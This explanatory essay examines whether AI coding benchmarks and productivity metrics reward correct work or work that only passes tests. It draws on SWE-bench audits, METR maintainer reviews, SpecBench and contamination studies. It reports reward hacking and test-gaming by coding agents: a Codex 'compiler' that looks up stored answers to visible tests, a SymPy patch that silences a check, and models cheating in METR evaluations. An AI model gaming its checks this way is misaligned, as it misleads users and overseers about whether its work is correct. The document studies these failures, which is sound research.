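# Do AI benchmarks and productivity figures reward correct work or work that only looks correct?

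## Output that looks right and output that has been checked

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete on numbers such as scores on standard tests, users' votes, the amount of text a model processes, and the lines of code it writes. Buyers and investors treat these numbers as signs of quality, and regulators have begun to rely on some of them. Each number depends on a rule for what counts, and applying that rule nearly always takes less effort than checking whether the work is correct. A high number may therefore reflect correct work or work that merely passed an easy check.

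A repair to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, shows how a fix can pass its tests and still be wrong. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) traces the fault to the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, that function returns something Python treats as true for any input, so the check for imaginary coordinates always raises the error. SymPy's developers corrected the check. CodeStory, an AI coding tool, left the faulty check in place but made it run only when evaluation is on. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but with evaluation off SymPy would now accept a point that had an imaginary coordinate. Wang and colleagues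 produced a test that tries to create such a point, which the developers' version rejects and CodeStory's version accepts.

CodeStory's patch is an example of apparent output, meaning work that passes the check applied to it or pleases its reader, whether or not it is correct. (Researchers in automated program repair call such a patch "plausible".) Much apparent output is good. Verified correctness is a stronger claim. It means that a check strong enough for the intended use has established that the work is right, and that someone knows or has estimated how often that check errs.

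### Benchmarks and graders

CodeStory wrote its patch for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring answers, that people use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where surveyors cut a groove into a surface to support a levelling rod and measured heights from it. A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by benchmark score or by users' votes.

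A grader is the set of tests, answer key, person or AI model that decides whether an answer passes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each built from a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that a maintainer reviews and then merges or refuses. Its grader runs the test files that the original pull request modified. At least one test that failed before the repair must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. A false accept is a wrong answer that the grader passes, as happened with the SymPy patch, and a false reject is a correct answer that it fails.

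AI models process language in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word, and sellers bill most AI use by the token. Buyers pay the same rate per token whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Why correctness is costly to establish

People rarely write down everything they want from a task. One task taken from Django, a Python framework for websites, was to change how the program hands a password to a database. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' version converts every password to text first. The tests used only one password, which was already text. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 AI-written patches that passed the tests without this conversion, and they count all 25 as wrong. That seems fair given how the new method works, but it requires a judgement about what the developers intended, because the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise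 it, doesn't mention passwords that are not text.

Even with a complete specification, a set of tests covers only some of the situations a program will encounter. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, distinguish this from a problem that adding tests does not fix. Every test needs an expected result, which comes from an older test, a reference program or a reviewer's opinion, and that result can be wrong. A test can also run a faulty line without checking what the line produces, so high "coverage" (the share of code that the tests run) is weak evidence of correctness. In one measurement of how much wrong work passes, Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

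Comparing each answer with a known good one can reject correct work, because correct answers can differ. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' own repair. A grader that required matching code would have failed all 45.

That leaves human inspection, which is slow. To judge the SymPy patch, Wang and colleagues had to read the definitions of two other functions in the library before they could say what the bug was. Even a slightly different patch for the same bug needs a fresh reading. Some errors also appear only in use. If SymPy's maintainers had merged the CodeStory patch, the first sign of trouble might have been a strange result in a user's calculation months later, with nothing to connect it to the patch.

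Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show up. The widening gap between the two costs determines how much AI output is productive and how much is "merely plausible". Chat, images and short pieces of code found customers first, they argue, because a person can check them in seconds. The argument is theoretical and depends heavily on human checking staying expensive. The gap need not widen for tasks that a machine can check reliably.

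### Paying for one part of a job

Long before anyone ranked language models, economists worked out what happens when pay depends on the measurable part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a principal, such as an employer, who hires an agent for work with several parts, some easier to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills in the exam. Similarly, factory workers paid by the item may make more items of lower quality.

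When an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, a worker puts each hour where it pays best. Two tasks will both get attention only if an extra hour on either earns the same. An extra hour on a task that nobody can measure earns nothing, so with any bonus on the measured task, however small, the worker spends every hour on that task. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus. They assume that people do a fair amount of work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part goes undone.

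Suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between producing code changes and checking them. In an hour, the programmer can either produce three changes that pass the tests or check two changes and fix any faults in them. On a fixed wage, the programmer is willing to divide the time as the employer wishes. An employer who wants only checked changes does best with four hours of producing and six of checking. Now suppose the employer adds a bonus for each change that passes the tests.

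| | Fixed wage | Bonus per passing change |
|---|---|---|
| Hours producing | 4 | 10 |
| Hours checking | 6 | 0 |
| Changes that pass the tests | 12 | 30 |
| Changes checked and confirmed | 12 | 0 |

The measured figure rises two and a half times while the number of confirmed changes drops to zero. The size of the bonus makes no difference, because the programmer loses nothing by moving an hour from checking to producing.

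Whether the bonus leaves the employer worse off depends on how much damage a wrong change does. Suppose four in five unchecked changes are right. The bonus then brings 24 right changes and 6 wrong ones, against 12 right ones under the fixed wage. If a right change is worth 1 and a wrong one does damage of 2, the two schemes are equally good, since 24 minus 12 is 12. With smaller damage, skipping the checks is the better policy. With damage of 10, the employer ends up at minus 36. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result therefore depends heavily on their assumption that the unmeasured task is indispensable, which fits medical software better than a throwaway script.

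The result also weakens when the tasks help each other. In the version of the model where only one of two tasks is measurable, the best bonus rate on it rises and falls with the expression

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes work on the other more burdensome, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes burdensome on its own. The bonus should shrink if the tasks compete for the same hours, which makes C₁₂ positive, and grow if doing one makes the other easier, which makes C₁₂ negative. For example, a programmer who writes good tests while producing code has less checking left to do, so rewarding output would do less harm in that case.

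The same reasoning applies to AI, with a finite budget of computation in place of the ten hours. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) was an early attempt to apply it, and warned that focusing on the measurable task may degrade the unmeasurable one. Wang and Huang (2026) give a formal version in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Reward hacking means gaining a high score by satisfying the grader without doing the intended task. In their model, an AI system's work has many qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let w be the true worth of a quality, r the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ (between 0 and 1) the degree to which the system's behaviour follows the evaluation. The system then values a covered quality at λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one at only (1 − λ)w. If λ is one half and w and r are both 1, the system values the uncovered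 quality at half its true worth.

Their proof shows the direction of the distortion but not its size, because λ has to be measured by observing each system with and without evaluation. The distortion is also milder than in the ten-hour example, because training can give a system some tendency to work on qualities that nobody scores, so its effort on them need not fall to zero.

The popular form of the idea is Goodhart's law, which Thomas (2019) quotes in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

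### Who earns the score and who meets the error

Several parties stand between a model and the person who relies on its work. The developer trains the model and publishes its scores. A cloud provider supplies the computers and often sells access to the model. A tool vendor builds a product on the model, such as a coding assistant. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or service. A reviewer, usually one of the deployer's employees, looks over the system's output. The end customer gets the result. One company can fill several of these roles.

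Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as central to how developers release and market AI tools, and report an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on one of them, ARC-AGI. Errors in the tools' output, however, tend to surface later, when they reach a reviewer or customer, and contracts and liability law determine who finally pays for them.

A metric rewards apparent output when two conditions hold together:

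1. Wrong work can pass the check.
2. The party that earns the score does not bear the cost of the error.

If no wrong work could pass, chasing the score would do no harm, because the only way to raise it would be to do more work correctly. A party that bears the losses from its own mistakes also has a reason to check its work more carefully than the metric requires. Holmstrom and Milgrom find this pattern in fast food. Franchisees of the big chains kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, which gave them a very strong incentive to sell, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profit. But franchisees, unlike salaried managers, also own the restaurant's future value, so they would hurt themselves if they neglected its upkeep or reputation to sell more today. Catalini and colleagues fear that AI will put many firms in the opposite position, collecting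 the gains from unverified output while the risk spreads to everyone else.

A benchmark score is almost entirely separate from how well the work performs in use, because nobody runs the winning patch in a live product. The sections below examine whether commonly used benchmarks and productivity figures reward output that looks right or output that has been checked.

There is still a serious case for benchmark scores. Machine learning researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best existing score, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the field's "iron rule", and the field has advanced a great deal under it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a single image-recognition benchmark, ImageNet, set off the rise of deep learning in 2012. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science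 of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt grants nearly every complaint against benchmarks but still holds that they worked. His main evidence is that the ranking of models stays largely the same from one set of images to another, even though a model's accuracy on one set is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one. The ranking held even on a set that researchers had designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

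If that holds generally, developers can still use a leaky grader to find better methods, provided it leaks about equally for everyone. It would be less useful to a deployer deciding how many reviewers to employ, because that decision depends on how much of the work is wrong. Hardt doubts that the old stability extends to language models. They are trained on huge collections of web text, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data included more material resembling the test. Many language model rankings also combine scores from a wide range of tasks, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

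## Finding wrong work that passed the tests

Anyone who relies on a leaderboard needs to know how much wrong work the grader accepts, and whose it is. Researchers have studied this closely on SWE-bench, where the tests and many of the patches that passed them are public.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a selection from them. Most entrants are coding agents, meaning AI systems that read files, edit code and run programs with little human help. Grading goes as follows:

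1. The agent gets the text of an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and a copy of the project from before the developers dealt with it. It does not get the tests.
2. The agent hands back a patch.
3. The grader applies the patch, adds the test changes from the developers' own pull request, and runs the test files concerned.
4. A short program called a parser reads the log of the run and picks out the results of two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests check the repair itself. The "pass-to-pass" tests guard against regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work.
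5. If every test in both groups passes, the task counts as resolved. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

A task from Seaborn, a Python charting library, shows how little a test may cover. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers' test used only data with values missing from both the x and the y column. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. The patch passed the test, although it fails whenever only one column has a missing value.

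OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen the tasks before it released SWE-bench Verified. They looked for tests so specific that they would reject a correct patch, and for issue texts too vague to work from. The Seaborn test, by contrast, is too lenient.

### Stronger tests

A project usually has many more tests than the ones SWE-bench runs, so an easy way to look for wrong patches that passed is to run all the project's tests. Wang and colleagues did this for 877 passing patches by three tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They ignored tests that gave unstable results and failures that concerned only coding conventions. On average 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points. For instance, one of CodeStory's patches for Django stored session data in an older format, but Django's existing function for reading that format apparently could not read the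 data.

Wang and colleagues wrote PatchDiff to find mistakes that a project's whole test suite misses. The program compares an agent's patch with the developers' repair. It selects up to ten functions through which the project's tests reach the changed code. It then prompts a language model, GPT-4o mini, to write tests that call those functions and pass with one version but fail with the other. It runs each such test 20 times on each version and discards any whose result varies between runs on the same version. For 29.6% of the passing patches, PatchDiff found at least one test with different results on the two versions.

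Two programs can behave differently and both be right, so the researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right. Half of the wrong ones did what was requested but broke something else, as CodeStory's SymPy patch did, and six more handled only some of the cases. The researchers could not judge the other 51 because the issues did not specify the intended behaviour. One issue was about matplotlib, a charting library, crashing when a user tried to store a figure for later use. CodeStory's patch removes the figure's link to its drawing surface and does not restore it when the figure is loaded again, while the developers' version keeps the link available. The issue does not specify whether the link has to be available.

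From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about six points. The estimate counts all 51 undecided patches as acceptable. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Vague requests therefore make the estimate more uncertain than the small sample does.

UTBoost also uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write tests. The model picks the files, functions and lines where an extra test belongs, then writes dozens of candidate tests. When an agent's patch and the developers' repair give different results, two of the researchers read both and decide whether the original tests were too weak. With it, Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks were wrong.

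The parser caused nearly as much trouble as the tests. It misread log entries that ran over two lines, so in one Django task it treated the words "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Repairing the parser showed that 79 patches counted as passes in SWE-bench Verified were failures. Together, the new tests and the repaired parser exposed 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite.

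SWE-ABS, a later study with the same first author, searched much harder. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for the code that a repair changes or affects, then loosen any test that required the developers' exact wording, for instance in an error message. Next they had the model alter the developers' repair so that it was subtly wrong but still passed the tests, and write another test to catch the altered version.

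One such alteration was to a program that reads astronomical data files. The developers had changed the program to recognise "NO", the marker for a missing value, in any mix of upper and lower case. The altered version accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because none of the existing tests included "No".

The altered repairs were more useful than extra coverage. The first batch of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for lines that no test had yet run raised that number to 198, and tests aimed at the altered repairs raised it to 251.

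SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.78%. The agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average. TRAE, an agent running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches. The amount of wrong work researchers find evidently depends on how thoroughly they test, and even SWE-ABS may have missed some.

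Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. Faulty logic accounted for 47 and incomplete repairs for 35. Most of the rest involved mismatched data types or mishandled boundary cases. One of the logic errors involved the rule for showing a "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. The button creates a record, so it should depend on permission to add records, but the old code checked for permission to change them. The agent's patch required both permissions, which hides the button from people who may add records but not change them.

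Some of the new tests were also faulty. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests checked for a detail of the developers' fix that the issue did not require. In one issue, pytest, a testing tool, crashed when it displayed certain values. The developers chose to cut the displayed text off at 42 characters, and the new tests failed any patch that displayed more.

The researchers corrected these tests before computing the figures above. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15%, so nearly a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose tests needed correcting. Yu and colleagues report a false-reject rate of 10.6% (53 of 500), but that is a share of tasks rather than patches. The number of correct patches that the final tests still reject is unknown.

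The gap between 11% and 20% may come partly from how the two studies treat vague requests. PatchDiff's users could leave a patch undecided, whereas a SWE-ABS test must pass or fail it. The agents also differ, since SWE-ABS covers leading entries up to the end of 2025 and PatchDiff covers three older tools.

A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. The best agent resolved 45.89% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 78.8% on the easier SWE-bench Verified. SWE-ABS still exposed wrong patches in 97 of the 150 Pro tasks that Yu and colleagues sampled. They sampled only from tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the share is somewhat higher than it would be for the whole benchmark.

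### What the maintainers would merge

Passing a test suite is also a different standard from the one open-source maintainers apply. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked some maintainers to review patches.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the automated grader.

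The maintainers worked on GitHub, as in ordinary code review, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. The projects' usual automatic checks would not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, though projects normally expect a patch to include tests.

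Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

For example, if an agent passes the automated grader on 60% of the tasks and the maintainers would merge its patches on 27%, the gap is 33 points. The adjustment divides 27% by 0.68, which gives about 40% and narrows the gap to 20 points. In METR's actual results, the maintainers' rate was on average 34.9 points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Even with this allowance for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

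The adjustment is reasonable but rough. A maintainer who recognised a patch the project had already merged would be more likely to accept it, which would make the AI patches look worse by comparison. The human patches were also the final versions that projects merged, while the AI patches were first attempts.

Only some of the patches that maintainers rejected are false accepts. METR separates patches that failed to fix the issue or had bugs, patches that broke other code, and patches rejected for code quality, such as long-winded code or a style that ignores the project's conventions. A patch in the last group may work, in which case passing it was correct. The 24-point gap includes both faulty and untidy code, so it is not a rate of false accepts. It is closer to what a deployer would want to know when planning for reviewers, because someone has to spend time on untidy patches too.

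The mix of problems also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found functional faults in more of its test-passing patches. Claude 4 Opus replaced many outright test failures with patches whose only problem was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on it mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

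METR checked the 31 patches that had failed the grader to see whether any were valid. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the grader had rejected a valid patch in one of them, but OpenAI's audits of the benchmark, covered in the next section, suggest that the problem is larger.

METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of mergeable work. Each model got one attempt at a task and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after reading the maintainer's comments. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study used one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and it included no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its figures may not hold for the agents on sale in late 2026.

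The maintainers' acceptance rate rose over time, but by an estimated 9.6 points a year less than the automated score. METR treats this as weak evidence. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

### Tests that the agent cannot see

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent during a run. But in ordinary use, developers often give an agent tests and let it work until they pass, which makes the tests a target. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents build under those conditions.

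Each of SpecBench's 30 tasks is to write a complete program. The smallest, a parser for the JSON data format, takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The researchers hold out a second set of tests that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can select rows, join tables and group results, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The researchers designed the held-out tests to add no new requirements, and their reference programs pass both sets.

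They then compute

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 points. If the visible tests were a good measure of whether the software works, the gap would be near zero.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results were much worse. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and held-out scores averaged roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the method that steered its repeated attempts. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have larger gaps, although their visible scores were about as high as the stronger models' scores.

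The most extreme example came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it was asked to build a compiler for the C programming language. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each input and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

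Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The surrounding search program, AIDE, kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the partly working compiler and kept the table, which was reward hacking in the ordinary sense.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and never made the pieces work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped results could not find columns that came from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap between the two scores reward hacking, which stretches the term, since an agent may have tried to build the whole database and failed at the hard part. But the visible score is equally misleading in both cases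 for someone deciding whether to use the program.

The gap can be larger for longer programs. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000. Length is still a poor predictor of the gap on any single task, with an R² of 0.21 (1 would be a perfect fit). Longer programs are also harder to review, so people are less likely to read the code in the cases where the visible tests tend to be most misleading.

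When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to nine for the database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They argue that better tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no sign that it is needed. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and in some settings they widened it.

Human supervision does not remove the problem. Another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in 186,000 lines under continuous human guidance, passed all of a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs, such as one that gives three values to a function that takes two. A compiler should reject these, but this one accepted many of them. The suite that guided its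 development contained only valid programs, so nothing had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, and some of them built AIDE, one of the search methods compared. The results do not favor AIDE, which selected the lookup table. A bigger limitation is that the held-out tests are finite, so a program can have a small gap and still be incorrect.

Cheating can also greatly change a headline figure. METR reports a "time horizon" for new models. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. Researchers at Berkeley have also found that AI systems can pass agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

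### Whether the ranking survives

Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that the ranking of systems can hold even when their scores do not. In SWE-ABS, however, all 30 leading agents changed rank under the stronger tests, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard may not reflect the agents' real abilities.

Their own results support Hardt more than that conclusion suggests. They also ran the stronger tests on patches by 29 models that had only a basic command line. The scores in that group are much more spread out, and the stronger tests hardly changed the models' ranking.

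| | 30 leading agents | 29 models with a command line only |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 70.4% to 78.8% | 8.0% to 74.4% |
| Entries that kept their rank | 0 | 17 |
| Largest move | 11 places | 3 places |
| Rank correlation, old and new | 0.82 | about 0.99 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation for the 29 models follows from their published ranks. Claude 4.5 Opus ranked first before and after, and the eight weakest models kept their places.

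The 30 leading agents started only 8.4 points apart, or 42 tasks out of 500, so small differences in how many of each agent's wrong patches had passed the tests are enough to change the order. TRAE dropped to fifth place but was only 3.2 points, or 16 tasks, behind the new leader. Even with perfect tests, a score of 75% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, if the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters. The margin is smaller when two agents attempt the same tasks, but many places on the leaderboard were already uncertain.

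Still, the stronger tests lowered some agents' scores more than others', even among agents with similar original scores. OpenHands with GPT-5 fell 10.6 points from 71.8%, while an early version of an agent called Warp fell 18.4 points from 71.0%. Some of that difference may reflect remaining faults in the new tests, but even with the 53 troublesome tasks left out, 25 of the 30 agents changed rank and the correlation was 0.86.

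The evidence from PatchDiff is similar. After all the developers' tests were run, CodeStory ranked first, LearnByInteract second and OpenHands third. The order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues removed every patch that PatchDiff had flagged, but LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2, so most of that lead had come from patches of doubtful correctness.

Hardt's argument therefore holds on SWE-bench for systems whose scores are far apart. A model that resolves 70% of the tasks is very probably better at them than one that resolves 50%, despite the leaky tests. The leading products are only a few points apart, so their order depends too much on which tests someone happened to write. On SpecBench, almost every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so the visible scores barely distinguished the agents, although their held-out scores were far apart.

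## Finding correct work that failed and answers known in advance

When a grader rejects correct work, the system looks worse than it is. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI said that many of the tests reject correct work and that models had seen some of the answers during training.

### Tests that demand what the task never mentions

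The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. The company selected 138 tasks that o3, a 2025 model of its own, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they raised.

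They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the repair. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for features the task description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. A faulty test is one reason a strong model would keep failing a task, so the audited tasks should contain far more faulty tests than the rest. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The audit did not cover the 362 remaining tasks, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests accept at least some patches.

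A patch graded by a faulty test can still be wrong, so 59.4% is also not the rate at which the benchmark fails correct patches. This may partly explain why METR found so few valid patches among those that had failed.

One of the narrow tests concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code and comes with the code checker pylint. A user filed an issue saying that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name at the top. The name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem without adding a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The patch counts as a failure even if pyreverse now draws the right diagram.

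One benchmark task, taken from SymPy, has tests that cover more than its description. A function that finds roots in modular arithmetic was leaving out zero when zero was a valid root. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also dealt with two other issues, and the benchmark included the tests for all three but described only this one. OpenAI reports that models often made the requested repair correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

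In 2024, three OpenAI screeners reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks, but they still missed some with requirements that someone working from the issue alone could not guess. A reviewer who has the developers' fix at hand can easily overlook such a requirement.

### Answers the models had already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the tasks or answers later used to test it. SWE-bench is prone to contamination because its tasks come from popular public projects whose code and release notes AI developers use to train models.

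OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task use an option called `edit_only`, which Django introduced in version 4.1 and which the issue does not explicitly request. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django may have added such an option around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

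The company then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, tests and the developers' repair, and up to 15 turns in which to coax details out of the other model. A judge model rated how much each reply contained that the questions had not supplied. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

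- GPT-5.2 received a task number and a fragment saying that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the developers' exact change.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a short description of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It reproduced details of the issue and the repair to Django's username check, including the line numbers.

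The Gemini example is the most convincing, because a task number contains almost no information about the repair. In the GPT-5.2 example, the fragment gives away half of the change, but not the check for a missing password. The lines Claude quoted had been in Astropy's public code until the repair deleted them, so quoting them shows that the model had learned Astropy's source, but not necessarily the repair. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recall.

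Contamination can make narrow and wide tests much more misleading. Suppose two models write equally good code, but one saw pylint's repair during training. That model names its function `get_annotation` and passes. The other model's function works just as well but fails because it has a different name, so the score on such a task measures memory.

The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over those six months. Memory may not have caused the rise, since other models also set records and a model can sometimes guess a name from a project's conventions. But high scores are now hard to explain without memory. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by a company that sells access to coding models, lists a self-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 25, so it passed at least 57 of the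 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed.

Some SWE-bench tasks included the solution in the issue's text or comments. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check in which 32.67% of the successful patches were for such issues.

### How outsiders look for contamination

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer what a model was trained on. One way is to search public collections of web text for benchmark tasks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) introduced a tool for this and found tasks from SWE-bench and other benchmarks, most of them with the answer attached. This shows that the answers were publicly available, but not that a particular model trained on them.

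Another approach is to show a model part of a problem and see whether it can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) cuts a problem off after, for example, the first 60% and counts how often the model still gives the correct answer. With code, a good guess can look like a memory, so a comparison helps. In one study that *Cross-Context Verification* cites, models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on other projects. Much of their success evidently came from knowing how software projects are usually laid out.

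Researchers can also compare a model's passing patches with the developers' repairs. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for its own benchmark and found too little overlap for the models to have copied the repairs verbatim. But this check would not detect a model that reproduced only a required function name from memory and wrote the rest itself.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects instead. First, they described each SWE-bench Verified task to a model a little at a time, without showing it any code. Every model they questioned supplied some detail they had not revealed on more than 65% of the tasks, and part of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases in which a model only named an affected file, so it probably includes some good guesses.

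They then changed how each project looked without changing what it did. Their program consistently replaced the project's own names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It translated the agent's commands back to the real names. It also reordered the functions within files, rewrote the code around the bug, and reworded the issue. They ran the tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten versions still had the original bug and no new ones.

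With everything disguised, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell by 14.4 points, but only on 300 tasks that Chen and colleagues had chosen because they showed the strongest signs of leakage. Changing the names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

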